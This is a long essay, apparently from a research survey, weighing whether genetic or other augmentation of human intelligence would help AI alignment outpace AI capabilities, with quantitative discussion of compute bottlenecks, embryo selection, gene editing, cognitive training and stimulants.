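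Grace's argument supports augmentation even better than it supports growth, because somebody who thinks twice as fast can read the whole detective novel in half the time. But AI developers would think faster too, so the argument shows only that alignment needn't fall behind. The argument also depends on what augmentation does. Ten times as many people with IQs of 145 could run ten times as many projects at once, but none could follow a longer chain of reasoning than people with IQs of 145 can now. A few much more able people would be more useful for serial work.

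Yudkowsky's point about computing power doesn't carry over well to augmentation, because economic growth pays for more computers and making people smarter doesn't in itself add any. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same circle, suggested to Muehlhauser that augmentation might even make understanding more important in AI development, relative to hardware. That would help, since designers should find it easier to align a machine they understand. Muehlhauser agreed, but doubted that the effect would be large enough to change the outcome.

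One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that growth is too mixed to judge as a whole. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow growth but speed up military AI research. The same caution applies to augmentation, because a programme that governments ran to win an arms race would have different effects from one that parents used for their own reasons.

### Where would the new talent go?

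Much of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's list of objections to augmentation, concerns this question. He doesn't endorse every objection, but some give him pause.

He divides AI capabilities research roughly into "Red" and "Blue". Red research scales up ideas that already work, with huge data centres, large salaries and a lot of publicity. Blue research is the search for new ideas, which people can do with ordinary computers and conversation. He thinks Red research is more likely to produce a dangerous AI at any given moment, but that Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

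Augmentation would probably help Blue research more than Red research, because only Blue research is short of difficult ideas. That would make AI harder to regulate, since inspectors can find a data centre by its heat and electricity use but can't find a theorist working on paper. Red research would benefit more from extra recruits than from their greater intelligence. It offers money and status, and clever people have kept joining it despite prominent warnings about extinction. Benson-Tilsen fears that augmented children would grow up with the same warnings and salaries and make the same choice. AI developers might also speed up their work because they fear that augmented people would replace or stop them.

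Benson-Tilsen also thinks that added talent helps alignment less than it helps capabilities research. In capabilities research, ideas combine easily. A new training method may work with many existing designs and data sets, so one success leads to several others. Alignment researchers more often discover that some kind of solution can't work. He compares this to P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. Mathematicians have proved that certain families of methods cannot settle it, and anyone who doesn't know those results will probably waste years on one of those methods. He isn't sure how well the comparison holds, but if it does, newcomers to alignment have a lot to learn before they can contribute.

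Even equal gains might not help. People who want to build a powerful aligned AI have more to do than people who only want a powerful one. If they are losing that race now, speeding up both groups would only make them lose sooner. This is Bostrom's universal accelerator again, except that voters and politicians do not speed up.

Benson-Tilsen thinks regulation depends less on brilliant ideas than on patient explanation and on people having time to take in an alarming prospect and decide how to respond. Most of those people are already alive and would not be augmented. He also suspects there is a threshold beyond which rules stop working, as sometimes happens with tax evasion and pirated films. If researchers became much better at avoiding the rules and regulators improved only a little, control might fail suddenly.

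Recent events suggest that he may be too pessimistic, at least about Red research. According to figures from *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), local opposition caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026. People with no special knowledge of AI can evidently obstruct large-scale research, though they would find it much harder to obstruct Blue research.

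Even if AI companies recruited most of the augmented researchers, alignment could still grow proportionally more than capabilities research, because it is the smaller field. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 work on aligning it. Then 500 augmented researchers arrive, each doing the work of ten ordinary ones. If 90% of them join the AI companies and the rest work on alignment, capabilities research gains the equivalent of 4,500 people, or 4.5%, and alignment gains the equivalent of 500, or 50%.

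This is encouraging only if output depends on total effort. If progress depends on a few breakthroughs, 450 people more capable than anyone else in AI could have a far larger effect than 4.5%. Just a few of them could also come up with a Blue idea that everyone else could copy.

One could try to give augmentation only to people working on alignment. Muehlhauser considered keeping it secret so that only they could use it, but thought this looked "awfully hard". He could imagine an exception if the method had a nasty side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, which a few dedicated altruists might accept but most AI researchers would refuse. Benson-Tilsen's case for augmentation does not rely on restricting who gets it.

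Augmentation research could also speed up AI before making anyone smarter. Bostrom calls this a technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to produce another. His example is whole brain emulation. He and Yudkowsky both argued that work on emulation might teach scientists enough to build an AI before emulation itself succeeds. Bostrom thought an AI modelled on the brain could be more dangerous than one designed from scratch. AI researchers have already borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour to develop artificial neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Emulation seems the most likely form of augmentation to speed up AI this way, and embryo selection the least likely, because researchers can learn very little about how to build a mind from a list of genetic variants linked to test scores.

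### Do ideas or computers limit AI progress?

The slow-tests race assumes that AI development depends only on thought, while the slow-chips race assumes that it is limited mostly by hardware. Economists have studied which assumption is closer to the truth, mainly to predict what will happen when AI systems do the research themselves. Much of their evidence also applies to smarter people.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying far more computing for each employee, computing and people can probably substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the two are useless without each other, like buses and drivers, and above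 one when each can largely replace the other.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that clever researchers could make up for a shortage of computers. But a realistic experiment takes more computing power as the best models get bigger. When they counted how many nearly full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to about zero. That would mean that adding researchers helps little without more experiments, and vice versa.

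They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and had to guess some of the inputs. They assumed, for example, that every company's research computing was always a third of what it used to train its models. Cunningham and colleagues report a later estimate that seems inconsistent with this assumption, in which about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, said in a November 2025 essay that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise, as its page on *AI software progress* notes.

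For augmentation, though, the choice between the two estimates matters less than it seems. Suppose that thought and computing count equally in AI research, and that everyone thinks twice as fast but has the same computers. Under the standard formula that Whitfill and Wu use, research becomes 47% faster if the elasticity is 2.58 and no faster if it is zero. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an intermediate value at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. At that value, doubling the speed of thought makes research about 40% faster.

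In all these calculations, AI research becomes well under twice as fast. In the slow-tests race, dangerous AI would then take at least 20 years to build instead of 15, so alignment, which takes 17.5 years, would still come first. But the lead is small, and if alignment research needs computers as much as AI research does, it slows down too. At the two higher elasticities, alignment and dangerous AI would then arrive within a year of each other.

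The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, counting a better one as several ordinary ones. If augmented people would have ideas that nobody else could have, the formula probably underestimates their contribution to both capabilities and alignment research.

The history of AI contains a few ideas of that size. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, though he thinks the true figure could easily be from twofold to fiftyfold. Part of this comes from better training data, and part from a handful of inventions whose benefit grows as companies use more computing. In one set of experiments, an older design needed about six times as much computing as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, when both were tiny. With thirty times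 more computing, the gap grew to 26 times.

Extending that trend to the scale of recent large models gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of it comes from the transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody has tested the trend across the hundred-thousandfold increase in computing that this extension covers, so the exact number means little. But the result does suggest that rare ideas matter a great deal and show their value only on very large computers. Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of computing would prevent a runaway acceleration, but says there is plenty of room to disagree.

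Companies behave as if computers were scarce. Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The supply of chips has grown more slowly. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

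For now, AI development looks more like the slow-chips race than the slow-tests race. Suddenly having many more clever people in 2026 would probably speed it up much less than it would purely theoretical work. That supports Bostrom's verdict to the extent that alignment is theoretical.

### What if AI does the thinking?

AI systems are starting to contribute to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this could keep AI progress accelerating without more people or computers. They measure ability on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests and rates Claude Opus 4.8 one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They roughly estimate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating this way. The figure over the past two years was about 9%, which is probably too high because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports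 that AI makes them four times as productive. But the figure seems to be rising.

If AI passes the threshold, companies will get most of their thinking from machines long before any augmented child grows up. Smarter humans would then come too late to add much to the danger or to reduce it. If AI stays below the threshold because computers or data are scarce, smarter humans would face the same shortage.

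Augmentation could bring dangerous AI sooner if machines do most of the work but have poor judgement about which ideas to pursue. Cunningham and colleagues give this possible lack of "taste" as a reason AI research might still depend on people. Exceptionally able humans could then supply that judgement, the only thing the companies were missing, and every good decision they made would put thousands of machines to better use.

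Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is happening. The evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, but according to Globaia's summary of the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more. Companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. If the managers said that more researchers would hardly help, there would be less reason to fear that clever recruits might speed up the companies' progress.

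### Arriving late changes the race

Both invented races assume that everyone becomes cleverer at the start. Suppose instead that the augmented people in the slow-chips race begin work after 20 years, about when a child born at the start would be finishing university. The factories and power stations are ready by then. Dangerous AI needs another ten years of thought, which the augmented people do in five, so it arrives in year 25. Alignment researchers have done 20 of their 35 years of thought and do the remaining 15 in 7.5, so they finish in year 27.5. Dangerous AI comes first, although alignment would have come well before it if everyone had been augmented from the start.

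Today's shortage of computers is therefore only limited comfort, because it may be over by the time the augmented people arrive. Bostrom warned about a "hardware overhang", in which people have already built far more computing power than a good AI design needs and lack only the design. If there is an overhang in 2045, an idea from one brilliant person could make AI dangerous almost at once.

Augmented children will grow up before superintelligence arrives only if something delays AI for a couple of decades. Present methods might stop improving for lack of new ideas. That would give alignment researchers more time, but AI developers would then need the kind of ideas that augmented people are best at providing.

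A halt that only limited large training runs would stop Red research but not Blue research. Augmented theorists could spend the halt inventing more efficient designs on cheap computers, perhaps without meaning any harm, and somebody might use those designs as soon as the halt ended or failed. Governments could reduce this danger by restricting the publication of such designs and by paying well for alignment research, so that a gifted 20-year-old has a better option. They would have to start before the first augmented children chose their careers, and they would need the cooperation of theorists whose work very few inspectors could understand.

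## How much could genetic methods raise intelligence?

Many people who want smarter humans before superintelligence now place their main hope in reprogenetics, technology that lets parents choose or alter parts of a future child's genome. Companies already sell the simplest form, embryo selection, which might add six or seven IQ points to the child of a couple with ten embryos to choose from. A gain of fifty or a hundred points would require methods that nobody has yet made work in human cells, and genetic effects would have to keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them.

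### How embryo selection works

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers look for them by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. People with one version of a variant may score a fraction of a point higher on average than people with the other. A polygenic score adds up these small differences across one person's genome.

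A couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually end up with several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate each embryo's score, and the couple can then choose the embryo with the highest. This selects one of the children the couple might have had anyway, without changing any embryo's DNA.

Compared with choosing an embryo at random, the expected gain is roughly:

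gain in IQ points = M × √(R² ÷ 2) × 15

M is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve, where n is the number of embryos. For ten embryos, M is 1.54. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains across the population, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula halves R² because the genetic variance among one couple's children is only about half that of the whole population. If a score explains 10% of the variance, the expected gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × √0.05 × 15, or about 5 IQ points.

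Because of the square root, a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain. Extra embryos help even less, since M is 1.16 for five embryos, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) checked a similar formula by pairing the genomes of young Greek men into imaginary couples and simulating their embryos. With the scores of the time, which explained about 4% of the variance in IQ, choosing among ten embryos gained about three points.

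Shulman and Bostrom (2014) asked in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* what parents could gain with a far better predictor. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which in the formula means a score that explains half the variance in IQ. Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper.

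| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations in a row | less than 65 |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations in a row | less than 130 |

The last two figures are upper limits, because selection uses up some of the variation it depends on. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selecting once would probably have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years, and that repeated selection in the laboratory could bring very large changes.

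Their ideal predictor may be unattainable. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen estimated that common variants explain about a third of the variance in ordinary test scores, which would limit the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 points. Couples also lose part of the gain during IVF. A cycle typically yields about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When Branwen allowed for these losses, the expected gain from using a 2016 polygenic score fell from about 3 points to less than one.

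### What companies offer, and what critics say

Polygenic scores have improved since then. Aporia Magazine's *a new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that a score from the company Herasight explains 16% of the variance in cognitive ability, which works out to a gain of 6.5 IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos. In September 2026, its rival Nucleus Genomics released a model that it says explains about 19%. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* notes that the company's most striking number, 14.3 IQ points, is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The highest embryo's advantage over an average one is about 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives.

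Both companies rightly tested their scores on siblings. In the general population, a score can predict well partly because it reflects family circumstances, since parents who carry certain variants may also have more money or education. Siblings grow up with the same parents, so a score that predicts which of them does better is more likely to reflect the effects of their own genes. Herasight's score was only slightly weaker between siblings than in the general population. But it kept only 64% of its strength among Black Americans, because the studies behind such scores have mostly used people of European descent. If the gain shrinks in proportion, the best of ten embryos would be about 4 points above average for Black Americans.

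The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more sceptical. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he uses a large study of siblings to argue that even the best possible score of this type could explain only about 14% of the variance in IQ. The best score he knew of explained 4.9%. He puts the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos at 6 points at most, and notes that one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

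The companies' figures are above Gusev's ceiling. His estimate may be too low, since short and unreliable tests make genes look less important than they are, or the companies may be overestimating their own products. Outside researchers could settle this by testing the scores on siblings whose data the companies have never used. The dispute hardly matters for strong augmentation, because 14% gives 6.1 points and 19% gives 7.1.

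In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult, and recommended that it change or drop several claims. Nucleus is appealing. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM 2025) concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use, even for diseases. Its ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, places selection for nonmedical traits outside reproductive medicine.

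The advertising body's point is correct, but the average gain can still be real. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents choosing among ten embryos with a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. The child's expected IQ is about 106, but the likely range is 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of falling below 100. In real families with about ten grown children each, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

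Gains this small could still matter if many people used the method. Among 10,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 13 would score above 145. Raising the average by 7 points would increase that number to about 57. Embryo selection might therefore add a useful number of able researchers, but they would be no more able than today's best.

### Selecting many times before a birth

Animal breeders make large changes by selecting in every generation. In 2009 Shulman described how laboratories might do this with human cells without waiting for each generation to grow up, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would score a batch of embryos and keep the best. It would turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm, then combine these to make a new batch. It would repeat the cycle many times and then place one of the final embryos in a womb. Shulman and Bostrom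 hoped that each round would take six months or less, which would fit ten generations into five years.

The method has a social disadvantage. To avoid the severe inbreeding that would result from starting with one couple, a laboratory would need cells from many donors, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them and more closely related to each other.

The missing step is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which works in mice but not yet in humans. In 2016 Japanese researchers turned cells from a mouse's tail into eggs, fertilised them and got healthy pups, although only a few per cent of the embryos survived. By 2025 scientists had made early precursors of human eggs and sperm, but no mature ones that could produce a child. One forecast cited on the EA Forum page puts the first birth from such eggs or sperm in about 2036.

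In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calls a closely related difficulty, getting the chemical marks on DNA right, the main bottleneck for all strong genetic methods. These marks help switch genes on and off. Eggs and sperm have different patterns of them, and an embryo with the wrong pattern usually dies or develops abnormally. Scientists do not fully understand which pattern a healthy embryo needs, or how to give it to a cell that has spent months in a dish. Iterated selection would have to produce the right pattern after a long series of steps, each of which could add errors.

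### Choosing chromosomes

Choosing chromosomes one at a time would be much more powerful than choosing whole embryos. A person has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one from each pair, usually after the two have swapped some pieces. An embryo with an excellent chromosome 3 may have a poor chromosome 7, and parents choosing among embryos have to take both, whereas choosing each chromosome separately would let them combine the best available ones.

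If a score's variation were spread evenly over the chromosomes, and a couple could choose the higher-scoring chromosome from every pair in each parent, their child's score would be about 3.8 standard deviations higher than a random child's. Choosing the best of ten embryos would raise it by 1.1. With a score that explains 16% of the variance, 3.8 standard deviations correspond to about 23 IQ points. The couple would need about 70 trillion embryos to be likely to find the same combination by chance. Choosing the best two copies of each chromosome from ten donors would raise the score by about 11 standard deviations, or 67 IQ points, but the child would have up to ten genetic parents.

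Nobody can do this yet. Reading the DNA of a sperm or egg destroys it, so a laboratory cannot use it afterwards. Sperm form in groups of four from a single cell, so in theory one could read three and work out the DNA of the fourth, but Benson-Tilsen considers this impractical in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*. Biologists have long been able to move single chromosomes between cells in a dish, but the resulting cells cannot grow into a baby because they lack the right chemical marks.

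A 2025 experiment in Oregon came closer to producing functional eggs. The researchers put nuclei from human skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard about half of the chromosomes. About 9% of the eggs they fertilised developed for six days, but all of the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The eggs also discarded chromosomes at random, whereas selection would require control over which ones stay.

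### Editing many variants at once

Editing could add variants that neither parent carries. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) modelled the effects of changing up to ten variants in an embryo. It covered diseases and risk factors, but not intelligence. In the model, editing cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%, and of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. The risk of depression fell less, from 15% to 9%. Editing five places in the genome lowered "bad" cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

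These results depend on the assumption that every edited variant causes the effect linked to it. Often a variant is only close to the one that causes the effect. This matters little for embryo selection, because neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, but editing the wrong one achieves nothing and may do harm. If the two most important variants for coronary disease turned out not to be causal, the predicted reduction in risk would fall from 32-fold to less than tenfold.

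Visscher and colleagues think editing could conceivably make large changes to intelligence one day. The cholesterol result is a poor guide to how easy that would be, because it depends on strongly protective variants that nearly everyone lacks. Intelligence seems to have few helpful variants of that kind. According to Branwen's notes on *embryo editing*, the strongest variant in one large study adds about half an IQ point. Even if every edit added that much, a gain of 105 points would take 210 correct edits, and most known variants have smaller effects.

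Gene editing cannot yet make changes on that scale safely. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University altered two genes in early human embryos by base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The team avoided the widespread chromosome damage seen in earlier experiments, but the embryos still had edits in the wrong places, and some were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all carry the same changes. *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*, in Biopolitical Times, highlights these problems. The article comes from a group that campaigns against heritable editing, but the researchers reported the problems themselves. Nucleus plans to pay for the next stage of the work.

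Animal researchers avoid mosaics by editing cells in a dish, picking one with the right changes and cloning it. The company eGenesis has used this method to make pigs with 69 edits as a source of kidneys for people, although 59 of those edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence. Using the method in humans would raise the problem of chemical marks again.

Visscher and colleagues guess that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about thirty years. Shai Carmi, who also worked on the 2019 embryo selection study, and two colleagues replied in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Editing the brains of people already born poses different difficulties.

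### How far is it to seven standard deviations?

Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations is 105 IQ points above average. The table shows how much each method would raise intelligence from an average starting point, using a score that explains 16% of the variance and assuming that all the effects add together.

| Method | Gain in IQ points | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 embryos | 6.5 | Nothing |
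| Best of 1,000 embryos | 14 | Eggs made from other cells |
| Better chromosome of every pair, two parents | 23 | A way to choose chromosomes and make a healthy embryo |
| Best chromosomes from ten donors | 67 | The same |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations in a row | less than 74 | Eggs and sperm made from stem cells, repeatedly |
| Benson-Tilsen's target | 105 | |

Benson-Tilsen's estimate is similar. He favours a method related to iterated selection that would put cells through repeated rounds of meiosis, the cell division that shuffles the chromosomes and halves their number. If researchers learn to do this in a dish, he expects it to raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. He cautiously converts ten standard deviations of score into 50 IQ points.

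Starting with high-IQ parents would help, but less than using better polygenic scores. Two parents with IQs of 145 would have children who average about 125, because the parents' high IQs came partly from luck or upbringing. Adding 50 points gives 175, which is still 30 points short of the target. With a polygenic score that explained half the variance in IQ, about ten standard deviations of selection would be enough to reach the target.

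There is enough genetic variation to allow large gains in intelligence. If only 1,000 variants affected intelligence, all equally, and the better version of each was as common as the worse one, an average person would have 1,000 better versions out of a possible 2,000, because everyone carries two copies of each. The standard deviation would be about 22, so somebody with all 2,000 would be more than 40 standard deviations above average. No such person has ever lived, because the chance of inheriting every better version is so small.

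Nobody knows whether such a genome would produce a genius or even a healthy person. Animal breeding gives some reason for optimism. At eight weeks old, a 2005 meat chicken weighed over four times as much as a 1957 breed raised on the same feed, so genetic effects on weight kept adding up far beyond anything in the original flocks. Studies of people also suggest that most genetic effects add up instead of depending on one another, as Visscher and colleagues note. But modern meat chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure. Breeders could see and partly correct these faults because chickens grow up in weeks.

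People could have similar problems, because side effects on health and temperament would add up along with the gains, and some variants that protect against one disease raise the risk of another. Another concern is what Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law: if a change that improves the brain could easily have evolved but did not, it probably has a drawback. Like Bostrom and Ord, he replies that some of those drawbacks stopped mattering once food was plentiful.

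Repeated selection would also magnify flaws in the score. Gusev describes a study in which genetic variants that seemed to raise children's IQ when inherited tended to be associated with lower IQ when only the parents carried them. He doubts that the genes work this way and suspects that the data contain some distortion that nobody understands. A hidden error like this does little damage when parents choose among ten embryos, but ten rounds of selection would strengthen whatever the score measures, including its errors.

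A gain of 20 or 30 IQ points is much better supported than one of 105, because most of the children would still fall within the existing human range. Raising intelligence in steps of that size would allow checks on the children's health and character between steps, but would take generations.

Cloning would avoid the extrapolation and need no polygenic score, since it copies a genome that has already produced an exceptional person. Wei Dai included cloning in his 2011 plan for this reason. Branwen estimates that a clone of the best available donor would be three or four standard deviations above average. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but needed 79 embryos to get two living monkeys, and no one is known to have cloned a human being. A clone also could not be much more intelligent than the donor, so at best cloning could produce more people about as intelligent as von Neumann.

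### Would anyone be allowed to do it?

Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing, according to Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*. China imprisoned He Jiankui, who in 2018 announced the first babies with edited genomes. Many countries also allow embryo testing only to prevent serious disease. The United States has no such rule, so companies can sell IQ predictions for embryos there. Iterated selection involves no editing, but it requires laboratory-made eggs and sperm, which clinics in Britain, for example, may not use to start a pregnancy.

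The strongest reason for these laws is safety. Defenders of editing reply that every natural conception also creates a new combination of genes, and that doctors could use only combinations that already exist. About one person in two billion, for example, should by chance carry all ten of the protective variants against Alzheimer's disease. This is a good reply for disease prevention, but it doesn't help advocates of a seven-standard-deviation target, who want combinations that have never existed. An early failure could also end the field, because few governments would permit a second attempt if one of the first children were badly disabled.

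Children selected for intelligence could not consent to it. Parents make many irreversible choices for their children without consent, but most choose for the child's own sake. These children would be born partly to solve a problem for everyone else, and they would have to be free to become musicians instead. Benson-Tilsen suggests also selecting them for excellent health and sanity, which would reduce the gain in intelligence. Ten standard deviations of selection, divided equally between two unrelated traits, yields about seven in each. The reduction would be smaller if, as Branwen reports, variants linked to intelligence tend to go with better health.

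Inequality is already an issue because some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't (D'Agostino, 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). Visscher and colleagues calculated that editing would at first make the risk of disease more unequal, and would reduce inequality only once more than half the population had edited genomes. Public funding could make access fairer, but it wouldn't help people whose ancestry makes the scores less accurate until researchers had collected better data. An alignment project might need only a few thousand augmented people. Restricting the technology to them would be cheap, but would probably make the public more hostile to it.

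Coercion is a serious worry because the history of eugenics includes forced sterilisation in several countries and mass murder in Nazi Germany. Visscher and colleagues answer that genetic medicine in democracies is voluntary and that counsellors do not tell patients what to choose. That safeguard works as long as the state has no strong interest in the result, but a government that believed a few thousand brilliant children would decide who controls superintelligence might press suitable couples to take part.

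Ishii (2026) argues in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that policymakers should consider prohibiting even embryo selection, possibly with later exceptions for serious diseases. He fears that parents will treat children as products and resent those who disappoint them. Many children would disappoint their parents, because the gain is only six points and the likely range is almost forty.

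Opinion may become more favourable. In older surveys, only 13% to 28% of Americans approved of testing embryos for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first healthy baby was born in 1978. In one international survey, 64% of respondents in India supported editing for intelligence, far more than in any other country. Visscher and colleagues expect that if some countries allow such editing, others might feel they have to do the same to avoid falling behind.

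Legal limits therefore seem more likely to delay strong genetic augmentation than to prevent it. A project that needs only thousands of children could work in a single permissive country if scientists there had solved the biological problems and enough parents were willing to go first.

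## Could adults living now be made much smarter?

Adults have advantages over embryos as candidates for enhancement. They can consent, other people can judge their character, and a few already do alignment research. If doctors could make those few much smarter, nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. But nobody has yet shown a way to raise a healthy adult's general intelligence by even ten IQ points.

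Much of the evidence comes from test scores, but people who practise a test get better at it, and usually at similar tests, without necessarily becoming smarter. An alignment researcher needs an improvement that carries over to problems nobody has practised. Psychologists often report gains in standard deviations, and a gain of 0.2 is about three IQ points.

### Schooling and memory training

Education has the best evidence of any method. Its effect is hard to measure because people who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, using only studies designed to get around this problem. Some studies compared people who had scored alike when they were younger, and found a gain of about 1.2 IQ points for each extra year of education. Others used changes in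 compulsory schooling laws, and found a gain of about 2.1 points per year. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, but some districts made the change earlier than others, so researchers could compare young men's scores on army tests across districts.

The largest estimated gain, 5.2 points, came from comparing children whose birthdays fell on either side of the cutoff for starting school. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had checked whether this gain lasted into adulthood.

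The relevant figure for adults, 1.2 points per year, comes mostly from university education and is probably too high. A test at age ten doesn't fully predict ability at eighteen, so part of the gain attributed to university is an advantage the students already had. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in data on people born in Britain in 1970. They also corrected for an adult test that could not separate the best scorers. The gain fell to 0.4 points per year, so a four-year degree would add less than two points.

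It is also unclear whether education raises general ability. In the school-entry studies, children gained 6.2 points on tests of what schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic, but only 3.8 on other tests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, a 2015 study of Scots tested at 11 and again at about 70, linked education to better scores on particular skills, but not to the general ability that underlies all of them. Alignment work requires years of study, but the people who would be augmented first have usually done that studying already.

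In two trials, memory training did not raise people's intelligence, despite a promising early result. In the best-known exercise, called n-back, a person follows a sequence and responds whenever the current item matches the one n steps earlier. An early experiment reported that a few weeks of this raised fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. When other researchers tried it, in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, their volunteers improved at the exercise almost exactly as much as those in the early experiment, from about three steps back to about five. They kept much of the skill for over six months, but their fluid intelligence did not change. In the other trial, *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, people who trained online for six weeks did no better on intelligence tests than people who had not trained at all.

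*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies that found the same result. People gained about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like those they had practised, 0.3 on other memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on wider abilities such as reading comprehension. A gain of 0.8 standard deviations in general intelligence would equal 12 IQ points, which helps to explain the early excitement, but the gain in wider abilities equals less than 1.5 points.

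### Drugs and brain stimulation

Many students and office workers take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy people who were not short of sleep. A dose of modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved their test performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved it by 0.21, with larger gains in recall and sustained attention. Dextroamphetamine had no measurable effect. The average gain from methylphenidate would be worth about three IQ points and would last only until the drug wore off.

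Most of those studies used simple laboratory tasks. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem, in which a person sees objects with different weights and values and has to find the most valuable selection that a bag can carry. Guessing works badly because there are so many possible selections. Forty adults attempted these problems on four separate days, each time after taking one of the same three drugs or a placebo.

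The drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best answer, which was about half the time. But people worked harder, and on methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. Their moves also became more random, and each one achieved less. People who had been more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. The study tested only one puzzle and a single dose of each drug, so it doesn't show what regular use would do to a mathematician. Still, alignment research probably has more in common with the knapsack problem than with a test of reaction time, and the researchers most worth augmenting are those who are already above average.

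Brain scans suggest a reason for these results. In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) used data on 11,875 American children, several hundred of whom had taken a stimulant on the morning of their scan. The drugs changed activity in brain regions involved in wakefulness and reward, much as a longer night's sleep does. They had no detectable effect on the networks that control attention. Children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) did better at school and on tests if they took a stimulant, and children who slept too little got better grades if they took one. Well-rested children without ADHD reacted about a tenth of a second faster on stimulants, but their grades and test scores were no better.

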